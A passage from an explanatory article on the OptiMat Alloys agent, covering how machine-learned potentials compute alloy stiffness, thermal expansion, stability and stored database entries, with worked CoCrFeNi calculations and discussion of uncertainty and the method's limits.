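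Newer datasets use an approximation called r²SCAN, which is more accurate for many materials, but not reliably so for magnetic metals. In the same tests, a MACE model trained on r²SCAN data also gave volumes that were too small.

### Fine-tuning for one alloy system

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished potential further on DFT calculations for the alloy of interest, reduces many of these errors and takes far less data than training from scratch. The 2024 study of softening found that a single extra structure could correct much of the effect, because the error was so systematic. To improve stiffness predictions, *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Elastic Property Prediction* (2025) recommends adding stretched and compressed versions of the materials with the largest errors to the training data.

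Fine-tuning also works for a high-entropy alloy of niobium, aluminium, molybdenum, titanium and zirconium. In *A Study on the Fine-Tuning Performance of Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials (U-MLIPs)* (2025), it reduced two measures of error, probably for energies and forces, to about a fifth and a seventh of their original values. Both errors were lower than those of a new MACE potential trained only on that alloy.

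Zhou and Komsa (2026), in *Fine-tuning of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials for high-entropy alloys*, studied thin sheets of a sulfide that contains five metals. Five older universal potentials predicted its total energies well but did poorly on the mixing energy, the small difference in energy between the mixture and its separate components. Total energies vary over such a wide range that an error of tens of meV hardly shows on a chart, but an error that size can change whether a mixture is predicted to be stable. After fine-tuning, the mixing energies came close to DFT values. The material is not a metal alloy, but formation energies in OptiMat Alloys are small differences of the same kind.

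Fine-tuning brings back the work the agent was meant to remove, because someone has to choose structures, run converged DFT calculations and check the new potential. Ramakrishna and colleagues used 6,389 DFT structures for a potential trained only for iron–nickel, a system of just two metals.

Users without DFT skills therefore depend on how well universal potentials already handle disordered alloys. *UMA* (2025), which describes a family of potentials from Meta, introduces a test of this on more than 5,000 disordered alloys of up to six metals. The test uses special quasirandom structures in FCC, BCC and HCP, the same kind that OptiMat Alloys builds.

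## How stiffness, thermal expansion and stability are calculated

A machine-learned potential supplies energies, forces and stresses. To calculate a property such as stiffness from these, the tools in OptiMat Alloys deform the block or displace its atoms in a controlled way and record how the energy or the forces change. All these calculations start from a relaxed block, so a mistake in the relaxation affects every later result.

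### Relaxing the block without changing its shape

After the SQS search, every atom sits exactly on a lattice site, and the spacing is only an estimate from the pure metals. The program improves both with an algorithm called FIRE, which moves the atoms toward lower energy while adjusting the volume of the block. As long as the energy keeps falling, the atoms pick up speed and the steps grow longer. If the energy starts to rise, FIRE stops the atoms and starts again with shorter steps.

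Hu and Turlo run FIRE first on the graphics card, until no force exceeds 0.01 electronvolts per ångström, and then on the main processor, until none exceeds 0.001. Each stage runs for at most 500 steps. In a stiff metal, an atom under a force of 0.001 electronvolts per ångström is only about a ten-thousandth of an ångström from its resting position.

The block may swell or shrink during relaxation, but it keeps its shape. The program uses a setting in the Atomic Simulation Environment (ASE), a Python library. According to ASE's *Filters*, this setting allows only hydrostatic deformation, in which all three axes scale by the same factor and the angles between them stay the same.

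Without this constraint, an FCC block could turn into a BCC block without any atom leaving its place in the pattern. FCC can also be described as a body-centred pattern in a box √2 times as tall as it is wide. If the box becomes shorter and wider until it is a cube, the pattern is BCC. A composition with a lower energy in BCC could therefore become BCC during a calculation meant for FCC. The program's check of the crystal pattern would probably detect the change, but the user would still have no FCC result to compare with other alloys.

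The constraint has little effect on a large FCC or BCC block, because the three axes of a cubic crystal are equivalent. In an HCP crystal, however, the ratio of height *c* to width *a* can vary, and the program fixes it at √(8/3), or about 1.633, the value for tightly packed hard spheres. Cobalt's ratio is close to this, at 1.62, but titanium's is 1.59 and zinc's is 1.86. Fixing the ratio can only raise the calculated minimum energy of an HCP alloy or leave it unchanged, so any resulting error makes HCP seem less stable relative to FCC than it is.

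Elasticity theory gives a rough estimate of this error. If the lowest-energy ratio differs from 1.633 by a small relative amount δ, the energy per atom is too high by about ⅔*Gv*δ², where *G* is the shear modulus and *v* the volume per atom. For an alloy as stiff as CoCrFeNi, the error is between 0.1 and 0.2 meV per atom if the lowest-energy ratio is cobalt's and about 3 meV if it is titanium's. The formula is too crude for zinc's ratio, but the error would be tens of meV, enough to reverse many comparisons between crystal types.

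### Formation energy and mixing enthalpy

The formation energy compares the relaxed alloy with its separate metals:

*E*<sub>f</sub> = (*E*<sub>block</sub> − Σ *N<sub>i</sub>* *E<sub>i</sub>*) / *N*

*N* is the number of atoms in the block, *N<sub>i</sub>* is the number of atoms of metal *i*, and *E<sub>i</sub>* is the energy per atom of that metal in its most stable crystal structure. A negative value means combining the metals lowers their energy.

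The mixing enthalpy uses the same formula, but every pure metal has the same crystal type as the alloy. (Enthalpy also includes pressure times volume, but this is negligible for a solid at atmospheric pressure, so the database stores a mixing energy.) The formation energy and mixing enthalpy can differ in sign. In FCC CoCrFeNi, the formation energy includes the energy needed to put chromium, which is normally BCC, into an FCC crystal. DFT gives about 0.4 eV per chromium atom. A quarter of the atoms are chromium, so this adds about 100 meV per atom to the alloy's formation energy, which is only 85 meV per atom with MACE. The mixing enthalpy is therefore probably negative. Confusing the two could lead to the wrong conclusion about whether these metals attract or repel each other in an FCC crystal.

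A positive formation energy doesn't rule an alloy out, because the entropy of mixing can outweigh it. For four metals in equal parts and a formation energy of 85 meV, this happens above about 710 kelvin. An error of 14 meV in the potential, the upper limit in Hu and Turlo's alloy test, would shift this temperature by nearly 120 kelvin. The estimate compares the mixture only with the four separate pure metals, so compounds of these metals could still be more stable.

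The reference energies must be calculated as carefully as the alloy's energy. The article does not specify whether the program also relaxed its HCP reference for zinc with the c/a ratio fixed at 1.633. If it did, the energy of pure zinc would be too high and the formation energies of zinc alloys too low.

### Stiffness from 180 small deformations

The program describes each deformation of the block by a strain tensor, a three-by-three table. The diagonal entries are stretches along the three axes, and the other six are shears, which tilt one axis towards another. An entry of 0.01 means a stretch or shear of 1%.

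Nine entries give 45 pairs if each entry can also pair with itself. The program sets both members of a pair to plus or minus 1%, and the four combinations of signs make 180 deformations. For each one, it deforms the relaxed block, lets the atoms settle inside the new cell until no force exceeds 0.005 electronvolts per ångström, and records the energy. Atoms in a random alloy have different neighbours and respond differently to the same strain, so the alloy would appear too stiff if they weren't allowed to settle. At up to 100 steps per deformation and a tenth of a second per step, the calculation takes at most half an hour.

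The program then fits the energies to the formula

*E*(ε) = *E*<sub>0</sub> + (*V*<sub>0</sub>/2) Σ *C<sub>ijkl</sub>* ε<sub>*ij*</sub> ε<sub>*kl*</sub>

where *V*<sub>0</sub> is the volume of the undeformed block, ε the strain, and the coefficients *C* are the elastic constants. A least-squares fit chooses the constants for which the squared differences between the formula and the calculated energies have the smallest sum. Even a crystal with no symmetry has only 21 independent elastic constants, and a cubic crystal has three, so 180 energies leave plenty of room to average out numerical noise.

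A block that can't change its shape may still contain some stress after relaxation. This stress adds an energy term that changes sign when the strain does. Every deformation in the set has an exact opposite, so these terms cancel in the fit.

Stretching CoCrFeNi by 1% along a cube edge raises its energy by about 0.8 meV per atom, far less than a potential's typical error in formation energy. The method still works because that error is almost the same in every deformed block, so it cancels when the energies are subtracted. But the potential must be smooth. Six of the 180 deformations combine two opposite shears, which does little more than rotate the block by half a degree. ORB's energies are only approximately unchanged by rotation, so these deformations could add a little noise to its elastic constants.

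Other groups use different strains. In *Computational Design of Ductile Additively Manufactured Tungsten-Based Refractory Alloys*, Abdelmaqsoud, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) stretched their blocks by up to 1% but sheared them by up to 6%. They argue that shear produces a weaker response, so a machine-learned potential needs larger strains for an accurate fit. They confirmed that stress still rose in proportion to strain at 6%. A user who doubts a shear modulus from OptiMat Alloys could repeat the calculation with another potential, but the OptiMat article doesn't describe a way to change the size of the strain.

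### CoCrFeNi worked by hand

With MACE and blocks of 500 atoms, Hu and Turlo obtained average elastic constants for FCC CoCrFeNi of *C*<sub>11</sub> = 234, *C*<sub>12</sub> = 143 and *C*<sub>44</sub> = 135 gigapascals. The other stiffness values follow from these three:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk modulus, *K* | (*C*<sub>11</sub> + 2*C*<sub>12</sub>)/3 = 520/3 | 173 GPa |
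| Shear modulus, Voigt | (*C*<sub>11</sub> − *C*<sub>12</sub> + 3*C*<sub>44</sub>)/5 = 496/5 | 99 GPa |
| Shear modulus, Reuss | 5*C*<sub>44</sub>(*C*<sub>11</sub> − *C*<sub>12</sub>) / [4*C*<sub>44</sub> + 3(*C*<sub>11</sub> − *C*<sub>12</sub>)] = 61,425/813 | 76 GPa |
| Shear modulus, mean, *G* | (99.2 + 75.6)/2 | 87 GPa |
| Young's modulus | 9*KG*/(3*K* + *G*) | 224 GPa |
| Poisson's ratio | (3*K* − 2*G*)/(6*K* + 2*G*) | 0.28 |
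| Zener anisotropy, *A* | 2*C*<sub>44</sub>/(*C*<sub>11</sub> − *C*<sub>12</sub>) = 270/91 | 2.97 |
| Pugh ratio, *K*/*G* | 173.3/87.4 | 1.98 |

The published average for Young's modulus is 225 gigapascals, so the hand calculation agrees to within rounding.

A bulk modulus of 173 gigapascals means that a pressure of about 1.7 gigapascals, or 17,000 atmospheres, is needed to reduce the alloy's volume by 1%. Young's modulus measures resistance to stretching in one direction. A rod of this alloy one metre long and one square centimetre in cross-section would stretch by about 0.44 millimetres under a load of one tonne, slightly less than a steel rod of the same size.

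The program calculates two shear moduli because the simulation describes a single crystal, while ordinary metal consists of many grains that point in different directions. Voigt's formula gives an upper limit by assuming that all grains deform by the same amount, and Reuss's gives a lower limit by assuming that they all carry the same stress. The program follows common practice and takes the mean, known as the Hill average.

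The limits are far apart because the crystal is much stiffer in some directions than in others. A Zener anisotropy of 1 would mean equal stiffness in all directions. This crystal's value of 2.97 means it resists one kind of shear about three times as strongly as another. The same constants give a Young's modulus of about 126 gigapascals along a cube edge and 322 along the cube's diagonal. The average of 224 therefore applies only if the grains are randomly oriented. Grains often line up in sputtered films and 3D-printed parts, and the measured stiffness then depends on the test direction. The program also calculates stiffness along individual directions, which is more useful for such samples.

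The constants can also be used to check whether a crystal is mechanically stable. A cubic crystal resists every small deformation if *C*<sub>11</sub> − *C*<sub>12</sub>, *C*<sub>11</sub> + 2*C*<sub>12</sub> and *C*<sub>44</sub> are all positive. For CoCrFeNi, these values are 91, 520 and 135 gigapascals, so it passes easily. But a crystal can pass this test without being the most stable form of the material. Diamond passes, for example, although graphite has the lower free energy at room temperature and pressure.

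### How far to trust the ductility rule

Hu and Turlo use the Pugh ratio as an indicator of ductility, with values above 1.75 suggesting that a metal is ductile. The idea is that the bulk modulus reflects how strongly a metal resists fracture, and the shear modulus reflects how strongly its atomic layers resist sliding past each other. If sliding is easier than breaking, the metal should bend before it cracks. CoCrFeNi has a ratio of 1.98, which suggests it is ductile.

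According to Senkov and Miracle (2021), in *Generalization of intrinsic ductile-to-brittle criteria by Pugh and Pettifor*, Pugh found only a trend among pure metals in the 1950s and proposed no critical value, although *First principles-based design of lightweight high entropy alloys* attributes the threshold of 1.75 to him. Later researchers placed the threshold between about 1.67 and 1.75 for crystalline alloys and well above 2 for metallic glasses.

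Senkov and Miracle also showed that the boundary should move with anisotropy. They started from another criterion, due to Pettifor, in which a metal tends to be ductile if *C*<sub>12</sub> is larger than *C*<sub>44</sub>. A positive difference points to metallic bonds, which have no preferred direction, and a negative one to directional bonds like those in brittle covalent crystals. Combining the formulas for the bulk modulus and Voigt's shear modulus gives

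*C*<sub>12</sub> − *C*<sub>44</sub> = *K* − (5/3)*G*<sub>Voigt</sub>

so Pettifor's difference changes sign when *K*/*G*<sub>Voigt</sub> is 5/3, or 1.67. The Pugh ratio normally uses the mean shear modulus, which is smaller than Voigt's in an anisotropic crystal, and this raises the threshold. It is 1.67 for a crystal with equal stiffness in all directions, about 1.75 for a Zener anisotropy of 2, and about 1.89 for 3.

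For CoCrFeNi the relevant threshold is therefore 1.89 rather than 1.75. *C*<sub>12</sub> exceeds *C*<sub>44</sub> by only 8 gigapascals, which is within the errors of the potentials. In Nitol and colleagues' calculations, short-range order alone changes the difference from +2 to −10 gigapascals, which would class the alloy as brittle, although it is well known to be ductile.

Tungsten shows a more serious weakness in these criteria. Its measured elastic constants are about 523, 204 and 160 gigapascals, which give a Pugh ratio of 1.9. Because tungsten is almost perfectly isotropic, its threshold is 1.67, so it passes both criteria for ductility. But Abdelmaqsoud and colleagues note that even defect-free tungsten becomes ductile only at a temperature between 300 and 700 °C. Metals bend when dislocations move. These are line defects that let one layer of atoms slip over another a little at a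 time. In BCC metals such as tungsten, dislocations move much more easily when the metal is hot. Elastic constants calculated for a perfect crystal at absolute zero don't account for dislocations or the effect of temperature on their movement.

Singh, Vela and colleagues (2023), in *A ductility metric for refractory-based multi-principal-element alloys*, compared the Pugh ratio, Pettifor's difference and two other indicators with how far 56 refractory alloys could be compressed before they fractured. All four indicators correlated only weakly with the measurements. They proposed instead a measure that combines the number of valence electrons with how far the atoms move from their ideal sites during relaxation. This measure separated the alloys known to be ductile from the brittle ones in their comparison. OptiMat Alloys already stores the relaxed atoms, so it could calculate the measure with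 hardly any extra computing, but someone would first have to test whether its potentials predict the small displacements well enough.

The best evidence for the Pugh ratio comes from alloys within one family. Abdelmaqsoud and colleagues 3D-printed mixtures of tungsten, tantalum and niobium and measured the total length of the fine cracks between the grains. They analysed six alloys with about 10% niobium and between 23 and 80% tungsten. The two with the least tungsten had no visible cracks of this kind, while the other four had them throughout. The calculated ratio followed this trend reasonably well, but only when (*C*<sub>11</sub> − *C*<sub>12</sub>)/2 replaced the average shear modulus. The group chose this quantity because it describes the type of deformation that leads tungsten to split. The ordinary Pugh ratio, calculated with DFT, was highest at 40 to 50% tungsten, although the printed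 alloy with 51% cracked and the one with 23% did not.

The comparison covered only six alloys, and any quantity that changes steadily with tungsten content would have matched the cracks about as well. The UMA potential also did not reproduce the peak found with DFT, and MACE-OMAT, the model family that includes OptiMat's MACE potential, predicted the wrong order of ductility for the pure metals (the correct order is niobium, then tantalum, then tungsten).

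*First principles-based design* concludes that the 1.75 rule gives only qualitative predictions for high-entropy alloys, which seems right. The ratio may help rank similar alloys if a few have already been tested in the laboratory. Senkov and Miracle's correction also applies only to cubic crystals, so HCP alloys have no equivalent threshold.

### Thermal properties from vibrations

The elastic constants are calculated for atoms at rest. At any real temperature atoms vibrate, which changes the alloy's volume and stiffness, and sometimes its preferred crystal type. OptiMat Alloys calculates these effects with the quasi-harmonic approximation.

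It begins with the harmonic picture, in which springs connect the atoms. The program displaces one atom slightly, calculates the forces on all the others, and obtains the stiffness of each spring from the ratio of force to displacement. Random blocks have no symmetry to shorten the work, so every atom has to move in three directions. That makes at least 144 force calculations for 48 atoms. From the springs and the atomic masses, the program works out the frequencies at which the crystal can vibrate. Each vibration of angular frequency ω contributes

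½ħω + *kT* ln(1 − e<sup>−ħω/*kT*</sup>)

to the free energy, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The first term is the zero-point energy, which remains even at absolute zero. The second becomes more negative as the temperature rises, and does so faster for low frequencies.

A model with perfect springs can't explain why metals expand when heated, because its vibration frequencies don't depend on volume. The quasi-harmonic method therefore repeats the calculation at 11 volumes, from 90 to 110% of the relaxed volume in steps of 2%. In most metals the springs weaken as the atoms move apart, so the frequencies are lower at larger volumes. At high temperature, the lower frequencies reduce the free energy by more than the energy needed to stretch the crystal a little, so the metal expands.

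At each volume *V*, the program adds the vibrational part to the energy of the resting atoms:

*F*(*V*, *T*) = *E*<sub>static</sub>(*V*) + *F*<sub>vib</sub>(*V*, *T*)

For each temperature, it then fits a curve to the 11 points using the Vinet equation of state, a standard formula for how a solid's energy depends on its volume. The lowest point of the curve gives the volume the alloy would have at that temperature and zero pressure. The free energy at that point is the Gibbs free energy, and the curvature there gives the bulk modulus. Thermal expansion is the rate at which this volume changes as the temperature rises.

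The heat capacity at constant pressure is *C<sub>p</sub>* = *C<sub>V</sub>* + α²*BVT*, where *C<sub>V</sub>* is the heat capacity at constant volume, α is the fractional increase in volume per kelvin and *B* is the bulk modulus. With the MACE results for CoCrFeNi at 300 kelvin, the last term, which comes from thermal expansion, is about 0.7 joules per mole of atoms per kelvin. That is about 3% of the total of 23.9, and the rest comes from atomic vibrations.

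The calculation covers a much wider range of volumes than the alloy reaches when heated. At 600 kelvin, the highest temperature calculated, CoCrFeNi has expanded by only about 3% from its relaxed volume. The wide range helps determine the curve's shape, but compressing this alloy to 90% of its volume would take more than 20 gigapascals. The potential has to be reliable under that compression too, and Du and colleagues found that force errors grow when atoms are squeezed together.

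Hu and Turlo report that the calculation takes four to six minutes for a block of 48 atoms, but the time rises steeply with size. They used 48 atoms for the thermal properties of CoCrFeNi because larger blocks would have taken too long on their graphics card.

For HCP alloys, the method scales all three axes by the same factor, as the relaxation does, although an HCP metal can expand more along its height than across its width. *Anisotropic temperature-dependent lattice parameters and elastic constants from first principles* (2025) describes a method that treats the directions separately and needs six vibration calculations for a hexagonal crystal, fewer than the 11 that OptiMat Alloys already runs. But a random block is hexagonal only on average, and without any symmetry that method would need 28 calculations.

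The thermal tool also gives only one kind of stiffness at each temperature, the resistance to compression. According to the documentation of the simulation program Quantas, calculating the shear modulus and Young's modulus would also require the vibrations of stretched and sheared blocks. An engineer who wants Young's modulus at 500 kelvin gets a value for absolute zero and has to estimate how much it falls between the two temperatures.

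### What the thermal calculation leaves out

The quasi-harmonic method assumes that the vibrations at a given volume don't change with temperature. This works well for many metals at moderate temperatures. Gong and Dal Corso (2025) found that quasi-harmonic elastic constants for BCC tantalum agreed very well with measurements from 5 to 500 kelvin. OptiMat Alloys' 600 kelvin limit therefore looks sensible, although tantalum is a pure, non-magnetic metal and a disordered alloy may behave less simply.

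The assumption fails when atoms swing so far that springs describe their motion poorly, a condition called strong anharmonicity. Titanium is a well-known example. It is BCC above 882 °C, but a harmonic calculation for BCC titanium at absolute zero gives imaginary frequencies, which usually mean that a structure would collapse. Large vibrations stabilise the hot crystal, but the quasi-harmonic method leaves them out, so it could flag a BCC alloy with a lot of titanium or zirconium as unstable even if the alloy has already been made.

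The method also omits magnetic disorder. When heat makes the atoms' magnetic moments point in random directions, the entropy rises and the free energy falls. A common estimate of the entropy is *k* ln(*m* + 1) per atom, where *m* is the magnetic moment in Bohr magnetons. For a moment of 1, complete disorder lowers the free energy by about 36 meV per atom at 600 kelvin. Much of this cancels when two crystal structures with similar moments are compared. But iron, for example, can have very different moments in FCC and BCC, and then the omission could change which structure appears more stable.

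The calculation also leaves out melting, because it considers only crystals. Tin melts at 505 kelvin, but the program could return a thermal expansion and a heat capacity for a solid tin-rich alloy at 600 kelvin without any warning.

### Why comparing two crystals is not a phase diagram

OptiMat Alloys can calculate the Gibbs free energy of the same composition in two phases, such as BCC and FCC, and plot both against temperature. At each temperature, the phase with the lower curve is the more stable of the two. A phase diagram is harder to determine because it requires finding the most stable phase or combination of phases among all the possible ones.

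The difference matters because an alloy can separate into phases with different compositions. Suppose the alloy's free energy is 40 meV per atom lower in BCC than in FCC, but a combination of a compound and a solution of another composition would average 60 meV below FCC. The BCC alloy would then tend to separate into those two phases. To rule this out, a researcher has to compare the alloy with every set of phases whose compositions average to that of the alloy. OptiMat Alloys has five simple crystal types and fills all of them at random, so it can't represent ordered compounds with more complicated structures, such as Fe<sub>7</sub>W<sub>6</sub>, or the sigma phase, a brittle compound of iron and chromium. An alloy of these metals could pass every stability check in the program and still partly turn into such compounds in a furnace.

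The free energy in these plots also leaves out the entropy of mixing. This term is the same for two random crystals of the same composition, so omitting it doesn't affect a comparison between them, but it does affect comparisons with separate metals or ordered compounds. A user building a phase diagram from the database's Gibbs free energies would have to add the mixing term.

The comparison also stops at 600 kelvin, well below the temperatures at which the phases form. Many alloys take on their crystal structure as they solidify, often well above 1,300 kelvin, or during a heat treatment at similar temperatures. Below 600 kelvin, the atoms in most high-entropy alloys hardly change places, so an alloy can keep a structure that is no longer the most stable one. If the BCC curve stays far below the FCC curve all the way to 600 kelvin, BCC is a reasonable first guess for the alloy's structure.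 If the two curves are close together or converging, the calculation can't determine the structure, and the user needs thermodynamic software with data for those metals, or an experiment.

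## How results are stored, reused and given error bars

Research archives use the FAIR principles for finished data. Hu and Turlo want to apply them to the results that OptiMat Alloys produces on request and saves in its living database.

Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues (2016), in *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship*, set out four requirements:

- Findable: each data set has a permanent, unique identifier and a detailed description, and appears in a searchable index.
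- Accessible: people and programs can retrieve the data by the identifier, through a standard communications protocol. The data need not be open to everyone, as *Workflow for health-related and brain data lifecycle* points out, but the description should stay available even if the data disappear.
- Interoperable: the data use common formats and vocabularies, so that other software can read them.
- Reusable: the description is complete enough for others to repeat the work or combine it with their own.

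Hu and Turlo argue that their entries meet all four requirements. The entries have unique identifiers, standard crystallographic file formats and a record of how the program obtained each result. The case for accessibility is weaker, because the database is a file on one researcher's computer and other laboratories have no address from which to retrieve an entry. Hu and Turlo count their plan to connect these local databases towards the accessibility requirement.

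### What an entry contains

| Part of the entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Identity | Random identifier, dates of creation and last change |
| Material | Composition, intended crystal type, number of atoms, relaxed positions and cell |
| Basic results | Raw energy, formation energy, mixing energy, density, atomic spacing, match to the crystal pattern, stability flag |
| Stiffness, if calculated | All elastic constants, averages for many-grained metal, values along individual directions, mechanical stability test |
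| Thermal properties, if calculated | Free energy, entropy and heat capacity at each temperature and volume, with a few summary values at 300 kelvin |
| Provenance | Potential and version, simulation settings, link to the parent entry if there is one |

The program stores single values, such as density or formation energy, as searchable fields. It stores tables and curves, along with the elastic constants and the moduli derived from them, in an unindexed block of text attached to each entry. A user can search for every alloy below a certain density, but to find every alloy with a Young's modulus above 200 gigapascals, the program would have to open the entries one by one. That is fast enough for a few hundred entries but would be slow for millions.

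The database flag `is_structurally_stable` means only that at least 90% of the atoms kept the intended crystal pattern during relaxation. The block can't change its shape, so an alloy that would be more stable as BCC can still be flagged as stable in FCC, and the same composition can be flagged as stable in several crystal types. The flag is useful for discarding failed relaxations, but it isn't evidence that anyone could make the alloy.

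### A hit and a miss

If a user asks for the properties of a 500-atom block of FCC CoCrFeNi and the agent finds a matching entry, it returns the stored values at once. If the user then asks for the same alloy with 5% molybdenum and the search finds nothing, the program builds a new block, relaxes it and saves it. Anyone who later asks the same question on that computer gets the answer immediately.

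The tolerance for differences in composition matters because a simulated alloy rarely has exactly the same composition as the material it represents. The 54-atom block of the tungsten-rich alloy, for example, has 0.86 percentage points more iron than the film it represents. If the tolerance were tighter, a search for the film's exact composition would miss the entry made for it, but a tolerance of a full percentage point could match an alloy with 0.2% titanium to one with none.

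### Identifiers that laboratories can create independently

OptiMat Alloys gives each database entry a standard random identifier called a UUID4. This lets laboratories merge their databases without the clashes that would occur if each one numbered its entries 1, 2, 3 and so on. A UUID4 has 128 bits, of which six are fixed and 122 are random, so there are 2<sup>122</sup>, or about 5.3 × 10<sup>36</sup>, possible values.

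The chance that any two of *n* entries share an identifier is approximately the number of pairs divided by the number of possible values:

*p* ≈ *n*² / (2 × 2<sup>122</sup>)

For a billion entries, this gives 10<sup>18</sup> / (1.06 × 10<sup>37</sup>), or about 9 × 10<sup>−20</sup>. That is about a tenth of Hu and Turlo's stated limit of 10<sup>−18</sup>, so their limit is correct. Laboratories can create entries for years without consulting each other or a central registry and still merge them safely.

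If two entries in a merged database have the same identifier, they are copies of one calculation and only one should be kept. Entries for the same alloy with different identifiers normally come from separate calculations and are worth keeping because they add to the statistics. The program also accepts short whole-number identifiers, but these apply only within one database, so citations in papers or laboratory notebooks should use the long ones.

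### The database in April 2026

Hu and Turlo's own database grew to 491 structures between October 2025 and April 2026, with new entries on 54 days. Of these structures, 360 (73%) are FCC, 65 are BCC and 61 are HCP.

| Metals in the structure | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 4% |
| 2 | 127 | 26% |
| 3 | 28 | 6% |
| 4 | 136 | 28% |
| 5 | 11 | 2% |
| 6 or more | 166 | 34% |

The entries in this breakdown add up to 487, four short of the total. Only 11 have five metals, although five-metal alloys are among the most studied high-entropy alloys.

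The number of different alloys must be much smaller than 491. Hu and Turlo's test of CoCrFeNi used fifteen arrangements for each potential and block size, which makes at least 90 structures, or 120 if they ran every size they mention. If these are all in the database, most of the 136 four-metal entries are for this one alloy.

The published element counts are inconsistent with this account. Copper appears 125 times and nickel 117 times, but chromium appears only 44 times. The CoCrFeNi test and the two six-metal alloys should have produced at least 150 structures containing chromium. The element chart may count distinct compositions instead of structures, or cover only part of the data.

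Hu and Turlo estimate that one researcher could add hundreds of entries a week. They say the existing database took a few hundred hours of computing time. If it took 300 hours, a card could produce about 275 comparable entries a week, so the estimate is reasonable if the card runs day and night. But a thousand laboratories working at that rate would need nearly a thousand years to calculate each of the 14 billion five-metal recipes once. Sharing would be useful sooner where many groups are interested in the same alloys, though the number of different alloys would then grow more slowly than the number of entries.

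### No shared database yet

Hu and Turlo write in their article that the pooled online database is still under development. GGBA's September report mentions only that the agent stores results for reuse and benchmarking. Empa's November announcement, as published by AZoM, also mentions traceability, but both descriptions could equally apply to a local file. For now, a laboratory can reuse only its own earlier results and those in any database that a colleague passes on.

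The DFT calculations that Hu and Turlo used to test the potentials are public on Materials Cloud, a platform for sharing computational results, and anyone may reuse them with attribution. Materials Cloud also lets researchers publish whole workflows with provenance graphs, which connect each result to the calculations and inputs behind it. A laboratory could share its OptiMat entries now by depositing a copy of its database in a public archive. The copy would have a permanent address, which would fix the weakness in accessibility, but it would not grow as the laboratory used OptiMat.

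### Three ways to estimate uncertainty

A single simulation gives a number without an error bar. OptiMat Alloys lets the user estimate the uncertainty in three ways, each covering a different source of error.

Repeated calculations of one alloy give slightly different values because the atoms in each simulated block are arranged at random. The standard deviation of these values, *s*, is how far a single block typically lies from the average. The uncertainty of the average is smaller, *s*/√*n* for *n* blocks. With fifteen blocks and a standard deviation of 2 meV per atom, it is about 0.5 meV per atom. The error bars in Hu and Turlo's tables are standard deviations, so they overstate the uncertainty in the averages that comes from the arrangement of the atoms.

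The average over fifteen blocks of 48 atoms (720 atoms in total) is about as precise as the result from a single block of 500 atoms. The choice between them depends on the property. The fifteen small blocks are quicker to relax, but calculating their stiffness takes about 80 minutes, roughly three times as long as for the large block. However, a single block of any size gives no direct estimate of the scatter.

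Estimates of scatter are unreliable when they come from only a few blocks. Hu and Turlo used only three arrangements when calculating the stiffness of 500-atom blocks with NequIP, and the standard deviation of one elastic constant rounds to zero. The true scatter could be six times the estimate with three values, but is unlikely to be more than about 1.6 times the estimate with fifteen.

Comparing averages for small and large blocks can reveal errors that all the small blocks share. With MACE, the elastic constant *C*<sub>11</sub> of CoCrFeNi is 236 gigapascals for 48-atom blocks and 234 for 500-atom blocks. The difference is about twice its standard error, so it may be real, but it is too small to matter in practice.

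The `recompute_structure` tool repeats a calculation with another potential, starting from the same arrangement of atoms to isolate the potential's effect. Its comparison doesn't include stiffness, so a user checking a surprising modulus also has to run the stiffness tool on the new entry.

The tool reports differences in raw energy between potentials, but these can come from the DFT data behind each potential. DFT programs usually replace an atom's nucleus and inner electrons with a simplified stand-in called a pseudopotential. According to a dataset page on Hugging Face, the OMat24 calculations used newer pseudopotentials than the older Materials Project defaults, including a different one for tungsten. Such a change can shift the energy of every tungsten atom without changing the physics of the alloy. Most of the shift cancels in the formation energy, because the program subtracts pure-metal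 energies calculated with the same potential. Formation energies are therefore a better basis for comparison than raw energies.

For CoCrFeNi, the choice of potential affects the calculated bulk modulus far more than the arrangement of the atoms does. The values from the three potentials span about 40 gigapascals, while those from different 500-atom blocks with the same potential differ by only about 1 gigapascal. An error bar that covers only the arrangements would therefore understate the uncertainty.

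### Why agreement does not prove accuracy

The three checks measure precision (how closely repeated results agree), not accuracy (how close the results are to the true value). Hu and Turlo acknowledge that the checks can't detect the errors that all the potentials inherit from PBE.

A simple model shows how misleading agreement can be. Suppose each of *n* potentials has a typical error σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation ρ, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 that they are identical. Then

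typical spread between potentials ≈ σ√(1 − ρ)

typical error of their average = σ√[(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*]

If three potentials each have a typical error of 30 meV per atom and their errors are independent, their predictions would have a spread of 30 meV and their average would be off by about 17 meV. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the potentials seem to agree better because the spread falls to 13 meV, but their average is off by 28 meV.

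The correlation of 0.8 is only an illustration, but shared errors do occur. In Ramakrishna and colleagues' tests on iron–nickel alloys under pressure, every MACE model got the direction of nickel's effect wrong. A user who compared only those models would have seen them all agree on the wrong answer. Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because if two potentials give very different values, at least one must be wrong.

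Ensembles and Bayesian methods are other ways to estimate a neural network's uncertainty. In an ensemble, researchers train the same type of network several times, from different random starting points or on different parts of the data, and compare the predictions. Bayesian methods treat the network's parameters as uncertain and calculate a range of predictions from the parameter values that fit the data reasonably well. Both can help researchers detect when an alloy is unlike anything in the training data, but they will also miss a PBE error that all the data share.

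Their main advantage over comparing three ready-made potentials is that researchers often calibrate them. They compare the predicted error bars with actual errors on test structures, then rescale the bars so that they contain the right answer about as often as they should. Hu and Turlo report no such calibration for the spread between their potentials, so a user can't translate a spread of 10 meV into a probability. The 28 alloys they calculated with DFT would be enough for a rough first calibration, but only of the error relative to DFT. Measurements would still be needed to determine how far DFT is from the real metal. Hu and Turlo describe the three checks as a first filter, not as a replacement for Bayesian methods or for DFT calculations on the final candidates.

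### How a growing database can go wrong

Some mistakes in the conversation do little damage to the database. If the language model confuses weight proportions with atomic proportions, the user receives the properties of the wrong alloy, but the entry records the composition that the program simulated, so a later user who wants that composition gets a valid result. Mistakes in the potential, the reference energies or the code are more serious because they affect every entry that depends on them, and the agent returns those entries as readily as correct ones.

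Hu and Turlo argue that the fixed procedure makes every record consistent, so entries don't need to be curated individually. The procedure does ensure a common format and method, but that method can be systematically wrong for some metals, and entries may still differ in settings such as the length of the search for a well-mixed arrangement. Someone would still have to look for outliers, especially in a shared database, where most users would not know who ran a calculation or why.

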